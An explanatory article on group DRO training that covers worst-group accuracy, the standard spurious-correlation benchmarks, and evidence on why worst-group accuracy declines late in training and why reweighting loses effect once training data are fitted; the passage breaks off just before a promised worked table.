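# Why worst-group accuracy falls late in group DRO training, and what has been tried against it

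## What is group DRO, and what is worst-group accuracy?

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is a method for training classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training examples, where loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. Group DRO divides the examples into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss. It is meant to protect small groups, whose errors barely affect the overall average. Earlier papers used the idea for shifts in label proportions and for data from several sources. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied it to large neural networks that classify images and sentences, and benchmarks and textbooks now use that version.

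### Groups, features and the worst-group measure

Waterbirds is an image dataset for training classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of an existing collection of pictures and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land, such as a gull in a bamboo forest.

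The label in this example is the kind of bird, and the attribute is the background. A group consists of all examples that share one label and one attribute value, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) distinguish core features, which predict the label in every group, from spurious features, which predict the label in most training examples but fail in some groups. In Waterbirds, the shape of the bill is a core feature and the forest is a spurious one. The spurious feature fails for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, which are called minority groups because they have few training examples.

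Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all groups, on test data unless stated otherwise:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(\theta)=\min_{g}\ \Pr\big[\text{the prediction is correct}\mid \text{group } g\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The background-only classifier's accuracy is 0% on its worst group and 95% on average, if the test images have the same group proportions as the training images. The gap is smaller for real models but still considerable. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark collection by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, includes a task where models detect toxic online comments. A standard model classified 92.2% of all test comments correctly, but only 56.0% of those in its worst group.

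### Three training objectives

Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $n_g$ the number in group $g$, $m$ the number of groups, and $\hat L_g(\theta)$ the average training loss in group $g$. The usual loss $\ell$ for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. It is close to 0 when the model is confident in the right answer, and grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong one.

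Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary procedure, minimises the average loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat L_g(\theta)$$

The second form is the same sum, sorted by group. Each group counts in proportion to its size.

Fixed reweighting multiplies every example's loss by a constant, usually the inverse of its group's share of the data:

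$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{n}{n_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \sum_{g}\hat L_g(\theta)$$

The group sizes cancel, and every group counts equally. Drawing training examples from each group equally often has the same effect on average.

Group DRO drops the sum and keeps only the largest term:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \hat L_g(\theta)$$

The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 images of landbirds on land, 1,057 of waterbirds on water, 184 of landbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land. If the losses on these groups were 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 2.0, in the same order, the ERM objective would be 0.19, the mean of the four group losses would be 0.8, and the group DRO objective would be 2.0. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports these counts, but its table matches them to the wrong birds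 and backgrounds; Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, identify the group of 56 as waterbirds on land.

Halving the loss on waterbirds on land, from 2.0 to 1.0, would lower the ERM objective by 0.012. Lowering the loss on landbirds on land by 0.02 would reduce it more. Fixed reweighting counts one waterbird on land as much as 62 landbirds on land, so the same halving would lower the mean of the group losses from 0.8 to 0.55. The group DRO objective would fall by 1.0, and lowering the losses on the other three groups would not reduce it as long as waterbirds on land remain the worst group.

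### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the wider family that includes group DRO, minimises the largest expected loss over a set of possible test distributions. One common choice of set is every distribution within some distance of the training data, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that this can produce overly pessimistic models, trained to handle implausible cases. They instead use prior knowledge of the spurious feature to define the set as all mixtures of the groups, so the groups' proportions can change but the distribution within each group stays the same.

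There are infinitely many mixtures, but only $m$ of them need checking. Describe a mixture by its proportions $q_1,\dots,q_m$, which are non-negative and sum to 1, and let $L_g(\theta)$, without the hat, be the expected loss on new examples from group $g$. The expected loss under the mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member:

$$\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)\ \le\ \sum_g q_g\,\max_h L_h(\theta)\ =\ \max_h L_h(\theta)$$

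A mixture made up entirely of the worst group reaches this bound, so the two maxima are equal. With the invented losses, an equal mix of the four groups has an expected loss of 0.8, a half-and-half mix of the two minority groups has 1.4, and no mix exceeds 2.0.

A model with a low expected loss in every group therefore keeps a low expected loss however the group proportions shift. Its loss can still rise if the data within a group change, for example if waterbirds appear in a desert when the training images showed only forests.

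### The algorithm

The maximum is awkward to train on directly. Large networks learn from small batches of examples, and only about three in ten random batches of 32 Waterbirds images would contain any waterbird on land at all. A single batch cannot reveal which group is worst. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and shifts the weights gradually. The weights sum to 1, and Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, start them all at $1/m$. Each training step then has five parts:

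1. Draw a group $g$, with the same probability for every group.
2. Draw an example $(x,y)$ from that group.
3. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of its loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g\exp\big(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;x,y)\big)$. The constant $\eta_q$ sets how fast the weights move.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Change the parameters in the direction that lowers this example's loss, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;x,y)$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the ordinary learning rate.

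In practice the authors use batches in place of single examples, and the training time stays within 5% of that of ordinary training.

Suppose the groups have the four invented losses and $\eta_q=0.1$, the value Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used throughout. All weights start at 0.25. If the first draw is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2.0, its group's weight becomes $0.25\times e^{0.2}=0.305$. The weights now sum to 1.055, and dividing by that sum gives 0.289 for waterbirds on land and 0.237 for each of the other groups. The parameter step for this image is then multiplied by 0.289.

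One draw changes the weights only a little, but the effect builds up over many draws. In the next table, the losses stay fixed and every group is drawn once per round.

| Group | Invented loss | Weight at the start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.092 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.112 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.184 |
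| Waterbirds on land | 2.0 | 0.250 | 0.281 | 0.612 |

After 50 rounds the last group would hold more than 99% of the weight. In real training, however, the losses change. As the weight on waterbirds on land grows, training lowers their loss, and another group may then have the highest loss.

Because each update multiplies the weights, a group's weight is proportional to $\exp(\eta_q S_g)$, where $S_g$ is the sum of all the losses drawn from that group so far, so old losses count as much as recent ones. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) prints the five steps correctly, but its text describes the weights as a moving average, in which old losses would fade. A group whose loss has dropped to zero keeps its weight until the other groups' weights grow past it. If every loss is close to zero, each update multiplies the weights by numbers close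 to 1, so they change little.

Setting $\eta_q=0$ freezes the group weights at $1/m$. Since the first step already draws every group equally often, group DRO then reduces to fixed reweighting. The two methods therefore differ only in that group DRO updates its weights during training, and how much this helps varies by dataset.

Soma and colleagues describe the procedure as a game between two players, one choosing $\theta$ to lower the weighted loss and the other choosing $q$ to raise it. Their variant draws group $g$ with probability $q_g$ and then takes a full-sized step, which on average moves the parameters in the same direction as the original. For the original algorithm, the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps exceeds the lowest achievable by at most a constant times $m\sqrt{\log m}/\sqrt{T}$, so four times as many steps halve the bound. Soma and colleagues improve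 this bound by a factor of about $\sqrt m$ and prove that no algorithm can beat the best of their variants by more than a constant factor. These results assume that the loss is convex in the parameters, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Neural networks do not satisfy that assumption, so the case for using the algorithm on them is empirical, and Sagawa and colleagues report that it behaves well in their experiments.

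### The generalisation gap

Even a perfect optimiser would settle only half of the problem. Group DRO minimises the largest group loss on the training data, and what matters in use is the largest group loss on new data. Sagawa and colleagues call the difference the worst-group generalisation gap:

$$\delta\;=\;\max_g L_g(\theta)\;-\;\max_g \hat L_g(\theta)$$

Each group has its own gap, $\delta_g=L_g(\theta)-\hat L_g(\theta)$. The worst group on new data need not be the worst group in training, but $\delta$ cannot exceed the largest $\delta_g$. A model that generalises badly on a single small group can therefore have a small gap on average and a large one on the worst group.

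The group DRO objective contains only the second term of $\delta$. Suppose that between two points in training, the worst-group training loss falls from 0.30 to 0.01 while the worst-group loss on new data rises from 0.60 to 1.50. The later model is better by this objective, even though the gap has grown from 0.30 to 1.49. Something similar happens with large networks, whose worst-group test accuracy often peaks early and then declines. The convergence guarantee would not rule this out even for a convex loss, because it concerns the distribution from which the algorithm draws its examples, and in Waterbirds every draw from the smallest group comes from the same 56 images.

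Loss also differs from accuracy. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct label gets the highest score, so a group's loss can rise while its accuracy stays the same, and the group with the highest loss may not have the lowest accuracy.

### The four standard datasets

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets. The percentages in the table give the smallest group's share of the training data.

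| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation word in the second sentence, or none | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation (0.7%) |
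| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic | Mention of a listed identity, or none | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments without a listed identity (4.7%) |

Some of the datasets fit the gull example better than others. Waterbirds was built to fit it. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, being male is a strong clue to dark hair, since only 2% of the men are blond. But being female is a poor clue to blond hair because three quarters of the women are not blond.

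MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that 76% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. But only 7% of all pairs contain one, so a model cannot reach high accuracy using negation alone and has to learn other features.

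CivilComments differs from the other datasets in how its groups are defined. A classifier may treat the mention of, say, Muslims or Black people as a sign of toxicity. *WILDS* tests for this with 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. The groups overlap, because one comment can mention several identities, and they leave out comments that mention none. Group DRO was not designed for overlapping groups, so researchers train it on a coarser division, such as the four groups used for the table. A poor worst-group score on CivilComments can therefore reflect a mismatch between the training and test groups as well as a generalisation gap. It can also reflect harder or noisier labels in some groups, which *WILDS* could not rule out. The dataset is still in use. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) compares a new robust method with group DRO on the 16 groups,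 and *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) uses CivilComments and MultiNLI to study worst-group gains from better prompts.

Small groups also make the measurement uncertain. The smallest CivilComments test group, toxic comments that mention one of the less common religions, has 520 members, so at 70% accuracy the standard error from sampling alone is about two percentage points. For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues moved half the data into the validation and test sets to get enough rare examples. For Waterbirds, they could make as many composite images as they needed, and they split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets. The even split makes accuracy on the rare groups easier to measure, but it also gives whoever tunes the model a more balanced validation set than they would have in most applications.

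## What happens to worst-group accuracy as training continues?

Longer training lowered group DRO's worst-group test accuracy on all three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues used. They compared models trained for a few epochs (passes through the training set) with models trained until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. The models trained for longer scored 9 points lower on Waterbirds, 11 lower on MultiNLI and 47 lower on CelebA.

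### Short runs and long runs

The image model was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and the language model was BERT. Both had already learned general features from large collections of images or text, and were then fine-tuned, or trained further on the new task. The short runs lasted one epoch for ResNet-50 and three for BERT. The long runs lasted 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. All figures in the table are percentages.

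| Dataset | Method | Epochs | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy | Average test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 1 | 74.2 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| | Group DRO | 300 | 100.0 | 76.9 | 97.4 |
| | ERM | 1 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 93.8 |
| | ERM | 300 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 97.3 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 1 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 91.8 |
| | Group DRO | 50 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 94.7 |
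| | ERM | 1 | 14.2 | 25.0 | 94.6 |
| | ERM | 50 | 99.9 | 41.1 | 94.8 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 3 | 83.3 | 77.7 | 81.4 |
| | Group DRO | 20 | 99.0 | 66.4 | 82.0 |
| | ERM | 3 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 82.8 |
| | ERM | 20 | 99.9 | 65.7 | 82.5 |

Group DRO optimises performance on the worst group in the training data, and in the long runs, accuracy on that group reached at least 99% on every dataset. On CelebA, though, worst-group test accuracy fell from about 88% to 41%.

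Average test accuracy rose over the same period by 4.2 points on Waterbirds, 2.9 on CelebA and 0.6 on MultiNLI, so anyone tracking only the average would have had a reason to keep training.

Under ERM, worst-group test accuracy instead rose by 53 points on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA, and barely moved on MultiNLI. After one epoch, an ERM model still misclassified most of the rare training images. Further training fitted those images, and some of that improvement carried over to new ones. Group DRO had already reached a high worst-group accuracy within the first epoch, so its accuracy had further to fall. Rare images can also repeat many times in one epoch. If every group supplies a quarter of the draws, each of the 56 waterbirds on land comes up about 21 times.

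Sagawa and colleagues also plot the accuracy of every CelebA group throughout training. With the usual settings, both methods reach 100% training accuracy in every group, but the worst group does badly on validation data. When they repeated the experiment with an ℓ2 penalty a thousand times as strong and a lower learning rate, group DRO no longer fitted the training set perfectly, and its accuracy stayed high in all groups. Training for many epochs is therefore not harmful in itself, but it did harm in the runs where the model could fit the training set perfectly.

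The CelebA result is the most secure of the three. The worst group in that test set is small, so sampling alone gives a standard error of almost four points at accuracies near 50%, but this cannot explain a fall of 47 points. The Waterbirds result is less certain because it rests on one figure per setting, and repeated runs can differ by several points. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues ran their best group DRO configuration five times on Waterbirds, the standard deviation was 3.4 points.

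On MultiNLI, the three-epoch run probably doesn't match the first three epochs of the 20-epoch run, because their learning-rate schedules differ. BERT's learning rate falls steadily during a run, so by the end of the third epoch it is tiny in the short run but still large in the long one.

### Accuracy epoch by epoch

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy peaks early and then falls under both group DRO and fixed reweighting. They measured it throughout training, which, unlike comparing a short run with a long one, can show when accuracy peaks and whether it falls gradually or all at once. They used ResNet-50 and BERT, and trained for 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on each of the two text datasets. In the caption to their curves, however, they write that these methods "sometimes" degrade over long training, so the pattern may not hold equally on every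 dataset.

For each method and dataset, the authors tried 50 random combinations of settings such as learning rate, weight decay and batch size. They then selected the combination and epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. The next table gives the selected epochs, averaged over the five best runs.

| Dataset | Length of training | ERM | Fixed reweighting by group | Group DRO |
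| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 360 | 207.6 | 88.6 | 23.4 |
| CelebA | 60 | 37.1 | 6.0 | 15.4 |
| MultiNLI | 7 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| CivilComments | 7 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

On the image datasets, group DRO did best in the first tenth or quarter of training, and ERM did best after the halfway point. The text datasets showed no such contrast. On MultiNLI, group DRO did best more than two thirds of the way through a short run, slightly later than ERM.

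On Waterbirds, the epoch at which worst-group accuracy peaks varies widely. For group DRO, the standard deviation is 27.2 epochs, which is larger than the mean, and the best configuration peaked at epoch 6. For fixed reweighting, the best configuration peaked at epoch 3, although the average is 88.6.

The curves also average each method's five best runs, which flattens the peak if the runs peak at different epochs. Selecting the best runs favours configurations that learn slowly. On each image dataset, all five of the best group DRO runs used the lowest available learning rate, and on Waterbirds most of them also used strong weight decay. Worst-group accuracy could fall sooner and further in a run with ordinary settings.

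Differences in learning rate also help explain why Sagawa and colleagues did well after one CelebA epoch while Youbi Idrissi and colleagues needed 15. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used a tenth of the learning rate and batches half the size, so they took twice as many steps per epoch. With settings this different, the epoch at which accuracy peaks in one study is a poor guide to when it will peak in another. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a crude measure of how far training can move the parameters. By that measure, epoch 15 in the later study is about three times as far into training as the end of Sagawa and colleagues' single epoch. All 60 epochs of the later study amount to only a quarter of the earlier study's 50-epoch run, so a milder decline would not be surprising.

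Worst-group accuracy can also fall late in training with a linear classifier. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained one on synthetic data with one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. The core feature was enough to classify almost every example correctly. The spurious feature was less reliable, but the classifier learned it faster because it had a larger scale. With fixed reweighting, the classifier reached a good solution, but its worst-group test accuracy then fell with further training.

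### Collapse under fixed weights

Later papers found much steeper declines with fixed reweighting. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes and ignored the attribute. On CelebA, this gives blond and dark-haired people equal weight without using gender labels. They used two methods. Upsampling draws examples from the smaller class more often, and upweighting multiplies their loss by the ratio of the class sizes, which is 5.7 on CelebA and 7.9 on CivilComments.

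They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 Base, a more recent image network than ResNet-50, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. They trained without early stopping until the loss was close to zero, which on CelebA took about three times the usual number of steps. Worst-group test accuracy collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments under both upsampling and upweighting, and ended no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the rare group within the smaller class. They do not report a collapse on Waterbirds, whose classes are less unequal.

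Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reported a decline in worst-group accuracy on real datasets as well as artificial ones, though a milder one than LaBonte and colleagues later found. LaBonte and colleagues understate this result when they present the collapse as something earlier work had noticed only in artificial data. The difference in severity is plausible because Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose their configurations using group labels, while LaBonte and colleagues used standard settings and trained to the end.

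Larger models did not remove the problem. LaBonte and colleagues compared pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy generally improved with size, by up to 12 points among models that fitted their training data perfectly. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed level or fell as the models grew, with the worst results on CivilComments.

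Class balancing differs from group DRO, which uses the attribute as well as the label. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) came closer to group DRO by balancing the groups themselves. They used ResNet-50 and BERT, with three repetitions of each run. Worst-group accuracy again fell dramatically on CelebA and CivilComments with upsampling and upweighting. With upweighting, it also collapsed on MultiNLI and declined mildly on Waterbirds.

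On MultiNLI, upsampling did not cause the same collapse as upweighting, although the two methods are equivalent on average. They differ within any one stretch of training, where upsampling draws rare examples often and gives them ordinary weight, whereas upweighting draws them seldom and gives them very large weight. Hill and colleagues suggest that upweighting puts too much weight on noisy signals from the small groups.

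Zhang's thesis, *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (2025), reports the same collapse under group balancing. It draws on both papers, which Zhang co-authored, so it should not count as a separate replication.

These balancing curves don't include group DRO, but they are still relevant to it because group DRO differs from group balancing only in its changing weights. Those changes could either lessen or worsen the decline. The direct evidence on group DRO comes from Sagawa et al. and Youbi Idrissi et al.

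### A study where group DRO needed hundreds of epochs

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, seem to have found a late peak rather than an early one. Their group DRO runs often needed several hundred epochs to stabilise, and sometimes more than a thousand. Validation performance typically reached its maximum after several hundred epochs. Their experiment differs from the earlier ones in several ways, and most of the differences make a late maximum more likely.

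The study compares methods for repairing a model that already relies on a spurious feature. The authors trained ResNet-18 models, which are smaller relatives of ResNet-50, with ERM from random starting parameters and then applied group DRO to them. Most of these models had already fitted their training data perfectly, so the loss was close to zero and, as the authors point out, the first updates were tiny. Group DRO had to undo an existing solution, whereas in the earlier studies it started from general-purpose features.

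The authors used five sources of data:

- Squares consists of artificial images in which the model must judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background is the spurious feature.
- CelebA Smiling has a watermark whose opacity goes with the label.
- CelebA Blond uses hair colour and gender, as in the standard dataset.
- Camelyon17 contains images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals, with a different colour cast for each hospital.
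- Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size is a misleading clue to their stage of growth.

Every dataset except Follicles, which was left unchanged, had 800 training images and 200 validation images. Each minority group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. The "symmetric" versions had two minority groups and the "asymmetric" versions had one.

A thousand epochs of 800 images contain about as many image views as five epochs of the full CelebA training set, and Sagawa and colleagues trained for 50 epochs. But each of the eight rare images still appears at least a thousand times, so a network could easily memorise them.

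Strong weight decay probably worked against that. Delzer and Bender tried five strengths and found that 0.1 generally worked best. That is a thousand times the usual value, and Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO kept its accuracy on CelebA at the same strength. The long runs are therefore more like the strongly penalised runs in the earlier study than the ones that failed.

The way the authors chose their checkpoint, or saved model state, adds further uncertainty. They took the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, averaged equally over the four groups. In a minority group with two validation images, getting one more right raises that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average by 12.5. In the symmetric datasets, one such image counts as much as 49 images from a majority group. The highest score over hundreds of epochs can therefore depend on lucky predictions for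 one or two images. Even if that score comes late in training, accuracy may still decline afterwards.

The next table shows the test results when the authors used the true group labels. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | After group DRO | Average group accuracy before | After group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 50.3 | 51.1 | 61.3 |
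| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 58.8 | 68.1 | 77.1 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 4.8 | 51.3 | 56.3 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 42.7 | 59.4 | 64.0 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 39.4 | 72.7 | 73.0 |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 43.0 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 53.9 | 55.3 | 72.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 81.0 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 72.5 | 79.2 |

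Worst-group accuracy rose in eight of the nine cases. The gains were negligible on CelebA Blond, the closest here to a standard benchmark. Its test set has 165 images of blond men, so gains of 1.2 and 2.4 points correspond to two and four images.

CelebA Smiling illustrates how unreliable the selection was. In the symmetric version, group DRO with the true group labels ended with a worst-group accuracy of 4.8%. With group labels inferred from the parts of each image the model relied on, the result was 40.8%, even though many of the inferred labels for the minority groups were wrong. Delzer and Bender attribute such fluctuations mainly to having two validation images per minority group.

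In the same study, last-layer retraining converged within a few epochs but usually helped less than group DRO. No spare data was available, so the retraining used images that the model had mostly fitted already, which put the method at a disadvantage. A method that adds edited images to the training set had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases.

The study shows that group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy even after ERM has fitted the training data, given strong weight decay and enough training time. It does not test whether that accuracy falls over a long run with ordinary settings, as it did in the earlier studies.

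### Does group DRO end up no better than ERM?

Descriptions of the decline often fail to distinguish three claims: that worst-group accuracy falls from an earlier peak, that it ends at the level of ERM, and that it ends below ERM. The first claim has the most support. Sagawa and colleagues found lower accuracy after longer group DRO training on three datasets, and the curves from Youbi Idrissi and colleagues show an early peak. The collapse curves are also strong evidence of a fall under fixed reweighting on CelebA and CivilComments.

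Group DRO ends at the level of ERM on some datasets but not others. In the long runs by Sagawa and colleagues, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. Group DRO was ahead by 0.7 points on MultiNLI, which is within sampling error, and by 16.9 points on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brings no improvement in this regime, but their Waterbirds figures do not fit that description.

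Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that group DRO kept an advantage on average when they repeated their selection using only runs with weak weight decay and no early stopping. Averaged over the four datasets, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.5% to 70.2%, and ERM's fell from 73.5% to 64.1%, so the lead shrank only from 7.0 points to 6.1. The lead could still have disappeared on one of the datasets, as it did on CelebA in the earlier study.

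The figures do not show group DRO ending below ERM when both methods train for equally long under the same conditions. Group DRO does score lower in two comparisons where ERM was stopped early and group DRO was not. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got 47.8% from ERM after choosing its penalty and stopping point on validation data, and 41.1% from group DRO at the end of its long run. The ERM figure has a standard error of 3.7 points, so this difference is uncertain. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report 70.2% for unregularised group DRO, which is also lower than the 73.5% for tuned ERM.

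For fixed reweighting, LaBonte and colleagues compare balanced and unbalanced training over equally long runs. They conclude that upsampling and upweighting can end "no better" than unbalanced training (ERM). This supports the claim that worst-group accuracy returns to ERM's level on CelebA and CivilComments, but not that it falls below that level. Hill and colleagues compare their group-balancing methods only with one another, so their curves show how accuracy falls during training but not how it compares with ERM's.

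## Why do group weights stop mattering once the training data are fitted?

A model that cannot fit every training example tends to misclassify those with low weights. A network that can fit them all does not have to make this trade-off, and the weights lose much of their influence as training continues. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) found this for fixed weights. The weights depended on the class and not on any attribute, so the experiments measure how far weights can shift a network's predictions, rather than worst-group accuracy.

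### An effect that fades

In the main experiment, Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The training set had 5,000 images of each animal, so the weights were not correcting an imbalance. They tried 17 weight ratios, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. For each ratio, they trained for 1,000 epochs from nine random starts and recorded the share of test images that the network classified as dogs.

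Early in training, this share depended strongly on the weights. The differences then shrank, and by the end the share had no clear relation to the weights. The same happened on images from the other eight classes, such as ships and frogs, for which neither answer is right. Without regularisation, test accuracy ended between 80% and 85% whatever the weights.

The networks also tended to agree on individual images. For each ratio, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine random starts. On average, the votes for 82% of the 17 ratios agreed on a test image. Among networks that differed only in their random start, 78% agreed. This suggests that the weights barely altered the final classifier, although voting removes much of the random variation from the 82% figure and so raises it relative to the 78% figure.

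Extreme weights continued to affect predictions long after training accuracy had reached 100%, and only then did the predictions begin to converge. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise sentence pairs with the same meaning, the share of positive predictions took over 100 epochs to stabilise under the more extreme weights, compared with the three or four epochs for which BERT is usually fine-tuned.

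The fading persisted when they flipped 5% of the training labels and when they used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Three other changes to training had different results:

- An ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect.
- Dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each step, did not restore it.
- In a residual network, a relative of ResNet-50, some effect remained after 1,000 epochs. It vanished when they removed batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values within each batch.

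Byrd and Lipton also discarded some of the images in one class, then lowered the weight of the other class to compensate. Removing the images shifted the predictions towards the larger class, and the weights did not shift them back.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated much of this work with weight ratios up to 128:1, 500 epochs and three random starts. By about epoch 230, the networks classified half of the cat and dog images as dogs under every ratio. An ℓ2 penalty again restored some of the effect, and dropout did not. However, when the training set had unequal numbers of cats and dogs, reweighting made no difference even with the penalty, a conflict that Vo does not resolve.

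In another of Vo's experiments, on artificial data shaped like two crescents, with ten times as many examples in one class as in the other, reweighting still improved a small network after 10,000 epochs, so its effect can persist through long training. A further experiment came closer to the group setting, with cats and dogs in one class, cars and trucks in the other, and unequal proportions within each class. Its models scored about 50.3% on validation data, close to guessing, so we can learn little about groups from it.

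### Squared loss: the same end point for all weights

Neither study tested weights that change during training, as they do in group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues partly connect group DRO to fixed weights. They prove that, for convex losses and under mild conditions, the group DRO solution also minimises the average loss for some fixed mixture of the groups. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

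In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) analyse all methods that train on a weighted average of the example losses, including those whose weights change from step to step. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all belong to this class.

Their simplest case is a linear model that predicts a number, $\theta\cdot x$, and has more parameters than training examples. The loss is half the squared error. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, then follows this rule:

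$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{(t)}\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

Here $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ at step $t$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the bracket contains the model's current error on that example.

The weights and errors are numbers, so each step only adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. After any number of steps,

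$$\theta^{(t)}=\theta^{(0)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,x_i$$

for some coefficients $c_i$. The weights affect the coefficients, but they cannot move the parameters outside this set of points.

At most one point in the set fits every training example. Suppose two did, and let $d$ be the difference between them. Then $d$ is itself a combination of the inputs, $d=\sum_i a_i x_i$. Both points give the same prediction on every training example, so $d\cdot x_i=0$ for all $i$. It follows that

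$$d\cdot d=\sum_i a_i\,(d\cdot x_i)=0,$$

which is only possible if $d=0$, so the two points are the same.

Zhai and colleagues also assume that the inputs are linearly independent, so no input is a linear combination of the others. This guarantees that a fitting point exists and that the parameters approach it as the errors approach zero. Every reweighting method that reaches zero training loss therefore ends at the same parameters as ERM from the same start. The proof also works for small batches, because leaving an example out of a batch means adding none of its input to the parameters at that step.

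A second theorem shows that the loss reaches zero if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight converges to a positive value.

### A two-point example

Take two training inputs, $x_1=(1,0,1)$ with target 1 and $x_2=(1,1,0)$ with target −1, and start with all three parameters at zero. The initial errors are −1 and 1, so the first step leads to

$$\theta^{(1)}=\eta\,(q_1x_1-q_2x_2)=\eta\,(q_1-q_2,\,-q_2,\,q_1).$$

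The next table follows gradient descent with $\eta=0.5$ for two choices of weights.

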